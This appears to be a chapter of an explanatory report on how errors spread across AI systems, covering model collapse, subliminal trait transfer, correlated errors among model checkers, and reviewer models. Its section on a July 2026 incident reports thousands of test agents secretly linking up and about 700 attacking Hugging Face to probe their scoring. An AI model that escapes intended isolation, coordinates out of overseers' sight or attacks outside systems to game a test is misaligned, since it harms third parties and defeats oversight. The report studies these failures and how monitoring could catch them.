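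The researchers attribute the difference to how well the work divides. One agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news, but each move in the Minecraft task depends on the one before. To craft one object, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the materials. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. Many of the losses may therefore come from wasted effort rather than from spreading errors.

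### Agents that nobody meant to connect

In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents could communicate. In a July 2026 incident, agents became linked even though their developer intended to keep them apart.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and by July 13 they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out partly at OpenAI's offices.

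Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand. By the afternoon of July 11, the great majority of the agents using the channel were taking part in the attack. This growth suggests a reproduction factor above 1, although some of it came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11.

The agents were not independent even before they made contact, so assessing the risk by multiplying one agent's failure rate, as in the chain calculation, would have relied on a false assumption. Many had the same reason to look for a way round the test, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Once they could communicate, they combined their efforts and got further than any of them could have alone. One agent came to assign work to many of the others, as an orchestrator would, though nobody had given it that role.

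The agents also passed on a mistaken belief. After reading a paper about the test, they expected the scoring to include a certain check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. An early participant passed the belief to the agent that later coordinated much of the work. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, so this uncorrected belief may have driven much of the effort.

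People recognised what had happened only after the attack was over. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. That was 12 days after the first message on the channel and nine days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. The scale of the attack became public even later. Until METR published its findings on August 26, the public account described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

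Having a person read everything would not have been a practical safeguard. At 400 items a day, the reviewer in the invented example would need 175 days to read the 70,000 messages and files. METR's investigators also had more than a thousand very long records of individual agents' work. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the report.

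The conditions were unusual. The agents were taking a hacking test, and CyberScoop reports that the model that drove most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents that process invoices may never behave like this. But a company that relies on its agents being separate has to check that they are, because a system diagram shows only the connections its designers intended.

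A program could do that check without a person reading messages. By counting unexpected traffic between agents, it could have alerted someone on the first evening, when there were a thousand messages and no attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) claims that the automatic guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a check that could have alerted a person much earlier, but was not using it in this test.

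## How errors pass from model to model through training

An agent that receives a mistaken message may forget it when the task ends, but a model that trains on mistaken text can repeat the mistake in every later task, and so can any model that trains on its output. Researchers call training data generated by a model "synthetic data". Developers often use it deliberately, for example when they train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". They also use it by accident, because text collected from the web now includes a lot of AI output. Each pass from one model to the next takes as long as training a new model, so an error may go unnoticed for months.

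### How variety disappears

A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model fits a bell curve to the heights of *n* people and generates *n* new heights from it. A second model fits a bell curve to those new heights and generates *n* more for a third model, and so on.

Each model uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes its data most probable. It therefore sets the variance to the mean squared distance of the heights from their own average. That average sits in the middle of the sample, so these distances are slightly smaller than the distances from the true average. The fitted variance is on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance of the curve that the sample came from. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*k* of the original:

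| Rounds | 10 samples per round | 100 samples per round | 1,000 samples per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

The variance has a loop gain just below 1, so it shrinks slightly each round. A gain below 1 would make an error die out, but here it harmfully reduces the variety of the data, starting with unusual cases. With 100 samples per round, 100 rounds reduce the standard deviation to about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would fall from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. But the average also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and nothing corrects the error in the next round.

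Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance in each run still tends to zero. This is possible because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. A rise of 50% and a fall of 50% average out to no change, but one followed by the other leaves only 75% of the original variance. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs have a very large variance.

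Words disappear in a similar way, since a word missing by chance from one round's text can't return in the next. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. Over 100 rounds, a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, but one that occurs 10 times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance. They also find that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so collapse could take very many rounds with the datasets that developers use.

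Concern about this process, known as model collapse, goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next generation on that. Later generations predicted real text less well and sometimes produced text that the original model never would have. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

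### Keeping the original data

In most early studies of model collapse, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added each synthetic dataset to the existing data. Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that when data are replaced, the error of linear models grows in proportion to the number of training rounds. Gerstgrasser's team extended that analysis and proved that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulate.

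The average height example shows why. If every round adds a batch of the same size, the *k*th batch makes up 1/*k* of the total, so only 1/*k* of its sampling error enters the average. The expected squared error is therefore that of the first batch times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which stays below 1.65. If each batch replaces the last, all of its sampling error enters the average, and the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which keeps growing as long as the data keep their spread.

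The spread also survives if data accumulate. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that the expected variance then never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of the true value, where *n* is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real heights, that minimum is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. The models got worse when newly generated stories replaced the old ones in each round, but their error stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old. The larger dataset doesn't explain this, because models also got worse, though more slowly, on purely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. Keeping the original stories helped even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4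 had written them. Accumulating data didn't fully protect a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its images.

Later research has largely established that keeping old data prevents unlimited decline under standard assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even though the data accumulate.

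Turgeman and Tirer consider a more realistic mixture, in which every new batch contains some real data but nobody can tell which data is real. For bell curves, any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the model to the true curve, though this may take a very long time. In their setup, halving the squared error eventually takes about twice as much data if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and about 32 times as much if 90% is synthetic.

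Researchers still disagree about whether a bounded error is good enough. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues find in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that synthetic data mixed with real data generally continue to harm a model unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This need not contradict the results on accumulation, because a model's error can stay bounded and still be higher than if the model had trained only on real data.

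Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team thought the same result showed that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all their earlier data, and that developers don't do this. But they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Average error can hide this loss because rare cases contribute so little to the average.

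### Checking synthetic data before training on it

Developers can also filter synthetic data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed how good a verifier has to be, where a verifier is any person or program that decides which generated examples to keep. In their theory, every question has two possible answers, and the generator gets a share *p* of them wrong. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the next model learns the correct rule if

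*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as *p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ, so the verifier must let through fewer wrong answers than right ones. The reviewer in the invented example, who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, has a ψ of 0.20 and a φ of 0.95. Her selection would work even if the generator were wrong 82% of the time. Above the threshold of about 83%, the new model would learn the opposite of the truth.

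Such a sharp threshold requires two possible answers and unlimited data, and errors do more harm in real tasks. Feng and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples of a standard linear algebra calculation, and it solved about 20% of new problems to within 1%. A second model, trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers, did worse. When a verifier kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model matched the first when the verifier kept all the correct answers and roughly half of the wrong ones.

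The verifier does not have to be human. In that experiment it was a program with access to the solutions, and automated tests can do a similar job for code. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

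These experiments tested one round of selection. Over many rounds, the verifier's mistakes matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear models that repeated filtering pulls the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier only speeds this up. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse.

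In one experiment, a model that generated handwritten digits started with 500 real images and then trained for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. When the verifier had trained on 60,000 real images, the model came close to the quality of a generator trained on all 60,000 (a score of 21.2 against 17.6, where lower is better). With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. Even the strong verifier tended to reject the kinds of digit that were hard for the model to generate, which reduced variety. A human verifier could also reduce variety by rejecting whatever looks odd.

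### Traits that leave no visible trace

Filtering depends on the verifier recognising bad examples, but some harmful training data may contain nothing it could recognise as bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They did not give the student the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite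 animal was.

Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The results after training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model, for example, that it is Qwen or ChatGPT:

| System prompt in training | Wolf answers with the Qwen prompt | With no prompt | With the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
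| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the bottom row almost always chose wolves under the prompt it had trained with, but almost never under the Qwen prompt. Someone who tested it only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it had no preference for wolves.

Reading the data would not have helped either, because every list was a proper answer to a request for numbers and a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it. A likely explanation is that the instruction about wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to match those numbers, its weights shift in a way that also makes it more likely to mention wolves. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different starting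 models.

Rewriting training data may not stop traits from passing from one model to another. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted them. It concludes that filtering data by meaning may not be enough.

Still, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the Qwen prompt, the share of wolf answers peaked at 50.4% when the added set was medium-sized and fell to 10.3% when it was very large. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1 or for a preference for dolphins. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works,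 so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that the strength of the effect varies substantially across the 30 traits it covers.

A statistical check may find a transferred trait that a reader can't. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified such a trait without anyone specifying it in advance. So far its developers have tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B, and it assumes that the teacher model shows the trait consistently across tasks.

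### What people can stop by reviewing training data

No one can read all the training data of a large model. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person reading full-time about 390,000 years. People therefore read samples, or write rules for a program to apply to the rest.

A sample is good for finding common, visible faults. If 1% of the examples contain a certain kind of false statement, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 1 example in 100,000 contains it, the chance is 0.5%, even though a large dataset may contain many such examples. Once a reviewer knows about a fault, she can have a program search for it everywhere. Her judgement then affects far more data than she could read, and her mistakes can spread just as widely, as in the experiments with biased verifiers.

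Reading the examples helps much less against the loss of rare cases, because every example that remains may be sound. In the heights example, nobody would object to a list of people between 160 and 180 cm tall. A reviewer would have to compare the list with the original data to notice that the tall and short people were missing, which is another reason to keep the originals. A reviewer could also worsen the loss by rejecting unusual examples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

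A reviewer can guard against hidden traits better by checking where training data came from than by reading it. If she knows which model generated the data, she can avoid training a copy of that model on it, or test the student for the teacher's known habits under the system prompt used in the student's training. This depends on developers recording the source when they generate the data, since no one can yet reliably identify AI-written text afterwards.

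## Why a second model often misses the same error

If people can't read everything that models produce, a second model can do some of the checking. If each of two models misses one fault in ten, as few as one in a hundred will get past both only if the faults that one model misses are no harder than average for the other.

### What a second checker adds

Let *p* be the probability that a checker misses a fault, the same for both checkers, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0, and if both checkers always miss the same faults, it is 1. From the definition of correlation, the probability that both miss a fault is

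*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still catches 90% of all faults, so it would look excellent when tested alone. But it catches fewer than half of the faults that the first one missed. A weaker checker that missed 30% of faults would be more useful if its misses were independent of the first checker's, because only 3% of faults would get past both.

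### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

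The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but other programmers handled only one of these cases.

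Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programs written by people who had no contact with each other can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If a share θ of all programmers would get an input wrong, two programmers chosen at random both get it wrong with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to *p*² plus the variance of θ. This is the two-checker formula with ρ equal to the variance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), so the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

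For example, suppose one-fifth of all faults are hard to spot and the rest are obvious. Two checkers each miss a random half of the hard faults, independently of each other, and catch all the obvious ones. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. Both miss the same fault in 5% of cases, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults, because both miss only hard ones. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, although the checkers have nothing in common except the task.

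Critics, mostly from the UCLA group that developed N-version programming, objected that the experiment used students, a small program and no disciplined development process. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities had reached the same conclusion. In their own experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience also made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

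A more technical objection is that the task could be close to a worst case for joint failures, as Bishop (1995) suggests in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. When all the others are false, mistakes in every version become visible at once. If that happens on one input in ten, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, even if the underlying mistakes are unrelated. But the NASA task left little room for this effect, and grouping three versions there still reduced the failure rate only by a factor of about four.

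Voting did help in the original experiment. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single versions. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, groups would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs if the failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing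 them.

Taking majority votes in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that many of the programs shared.

### Why more voters stop helping

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The table compares it with three cases in which voters make mistakes only on hard items. On those items, they err independently and at the same rate. In every row, a single voter is wrong 10% of the time overall.

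| Items | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0% |
| A quarter are hard, and each voter gets 40% of them wrong | 8.8% | 6.2% | 0% |
| A fifth are hard, and each voter gets 50% of them wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A sixth are hard, and each voter gets 60% of them wrong | 10.8% | 12.6% | 16.7% |

In the last row, adding voters makes the result worse because a larger group is more likely to choose the most common mistake. As the number of voters grows, accuracy approaches the share of items on which the right answer is the most common one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states this for repeated answers from a single model. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of the voters find the right number and the other 60% each give a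 different wrong number, the right answer still gets the most votes.

A gate could instead stop anything that even one checker flags. In the third row, five checkers would then miss only 0.6% of the faults. But if each checker also wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, independently of the others, the gate would stop 23% of those items. The rule also wouldn't help with a fault that none of the checkers can detect.

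The effective number of voters is one way to summarise the loss. It is the number of independent voters whose average would be equally precise, and it equals *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the actual number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It can't exceed 1/ρ, however many voters there are.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten model judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would provide less evidence than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss,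 with nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge, and giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped.

On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, 15 models voting together got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without an answer key. When models erred on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper also concludes that the group "knows" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

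### How alike models' mistakes are

The largest of these comparisons, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models and uses their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's.

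Some of that agreement is due to chance. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 13%. The two results are close, at 40% and 34%, when measured as a share of the possible agreement beyond chance. This measure would be useless for reviewer models that only approve or reject, because two that are both wrong about an item always agree.

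Two models may agree more often than chance would predict even if they share no flaw. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake.

Even a few faulty answer keys can make stronger models look much more alike when their real errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each know the true answer to 90% of four-option questions, their real errors are independent, and 5% of the keys are wrong. When both models are marked wrong, they will have given the same answer 78% of the time. If each knew only 60% of the answers, the figure would be 37%.

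Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong. They also found that models from the same developer agreed more, even after allowing for accuracy. Faulty answer keys don't explain this second finding. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

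Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew it from the probabilities it assigns to the options. From this it subtracts the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the options:

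CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 80% of the time instead, their CAPA is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 is the maximum. Tempting wrong options and errors in the answer key can still inflate the result.

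Among 130 models, CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. The models were all openly available and from 2025 or earlier, but Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. Dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

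Evidence from code appears to show the opposite. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. The results may be compatible, because most of the other models in that study were weaker. A strong model could fail differently from weak ones but much like another strong one.

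### When a model judges work like its own

A reviewer model may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. For example, a model that would wrongly describe a drug as safe in pregnancy will accept that claim from any source. This shared ignorance differs from self-preference, in which a model rates its own work above equally good work from elsewhere, perhaps because the style is familiar. Removing the author's name may not prevent self-preference, since the style remains.

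Kim and colleagues showed how shared mistakes can distort grading even without favouritism. They used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models lost marks for being right where the judge was wrong.

Earlier studies found that model judges favour their own output, and developers often respond by using a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this removes the bias. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the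 multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so they would mark a similar model's mistakes as correct even if they had no preference for its style. Testing the judges only on questions they can answer correctly would help separate the two explanations. Choosing a judge whose style differs from the model's may fix self-preference, but if both models lack the same knowledge, the errors will remain until someone supplies the missing information.

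### What makes a second check more independent

Changing the prompt does little to prevent shared failures. When Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional solutions, the resulting programs failed on much the same tests as before. Voting among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44%, and reliability from 88% to 91%. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where programmers might most want a second check.

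Using a reviewer model from a different developer helps on average, but some pairs work much better than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. A low percentage doesn't by itself show that two models work well together, because it can also occur when only one of them is often wrong. A company choosing a reviewer model could test it directly by collecting faults that the first model missed and counting how many the reviewer catches.

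Giving the checkers different methods or information can change which faults are hard for them. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed in deliberately different ways, and found that this makes joint failures less likely. If one checker misses one-fifth of the faults and the other misses a different fifth, no fault gets past both, whereas some would if their misses were independent. A reviewer model could, for example, be given the original documents instead of another model's summary, which may leave out important facts, as the relayed library article did.

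Tools that run or measure something provide evidence that does not depend on either model's reasoning. For example, running the agents' launch programs on three points that form an obtuse triangle would expose the mistake about circles. But someone has to think of that test and know the right result. If the same model writes the code and the expected result, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, and they suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as programmers.

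Disagreement between two checkers can also warn of a fault. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long, because the aircraft could still land using backup procedures. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on 9% of faults, which a person could then look into. Both would miss another 5.5%, so those faults would pass without warning.

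A person may know things that no model has learned, and can ask a customer what an ambiguous request meant. But people and models can find the same things hard. For example, some students in Knight and Leveson's experiment and some coding agents in the 2026 repeat made mistakes when comparing angles at limited precision.

Automation bias can also make a person more likely to repeat a model's errors once she has seen its answer. In the mammography pilot study described earlier, when readers could see the AI tool's results, they missed about twice as many of the cancers that the tool had failed to detect.

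## When a reviewer model checks another model's work

A reviewer model that shares some blind spots with the model it reviews can still be useful if it catches enough of the other faults without raising too many false alarms. Companies already rely on reviewer models. At the firm He and colleagues studied, AI programs were reviewing 84% of pull requests by April 2026. Reviewer models also approve agents' actions and read mathematical proofs.

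### What the reviewer receives and returns

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a typical procedure. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code, each looking for a different kind of fault. A further step checks each suspected fault against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. The service then ranks the rest by severity and posts a comment on each affected line. A review takes 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25.

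The service neither approves nor blocks anything. A developer reads the comments and decides whether to change the code. The model does not answer replies. But the service also publishes a count of the serious bugs it found, and a company can write a rule to block any pull request where that count is above zero. The reviewer model would then be an approval gate, and a false alarm would hold up the work until someone dealt with it.

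Early reviewing tools usually gave the model only the changed lines. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole code base and run the code.

More information can also mislead a reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where reviewing agents accepted a misleading description of a change or a misleading comment in the code. Anthropic avoids this problem in the program that approves Claude Code's actions by removing the agent's explanations, so the program receives only the user's messages and the actions. When Anthropic restored the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the program got worse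 at spotting actions the user would not have wanted.

### Why finding a fault can be easier than avoiding one

Checking work can be easier than producing it. It takes some searching to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. A checker also needs only one error, such as an input that crashes a program, to show that the work is faulty, whereas the author has to get everything right.

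Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer model with limited computation. It found a large share of the serious faults in a test set while using a small fraction of the computation that the author model had used. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But the test set contained only faults that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed. With less computation, the reviewer's hit rate also fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

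The advantage largely disappears when the checker has to show that nothing is wrong. A thousand successful test runs do not rule out a failure on the next input. A missing feature is also hard to spot, because there is no faulty line to point to. Other faults can be recognized only with information the reviewer was never given, such as what the customer asked for or how another team uses the code. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or a test run.

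### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early model trained to review another model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to read a question and ChatGPT's answer, quote the faulty passages and explain the faults. For most of the training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. They then ranked several critiques of each answer, which was easier because they already knew at least one bug a good critique should mention.

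CriticGPT caught many more of these planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones.

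In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a person had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters did so for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a confident critique may have swayed the rater. The code in these experiments was also short, with no other files to consult.

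The reviewer that OpenAI later put to work has the whole code base to consult, and it examines every pull request at the company. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately made it report fewer faults so that developers would trust the ones it did report. In their reasoning, a comment is worth making if

P(correct) × benefit > cost of checking the comment + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. For a bug that would take a week to repair later, a much smaller chance would be enough.

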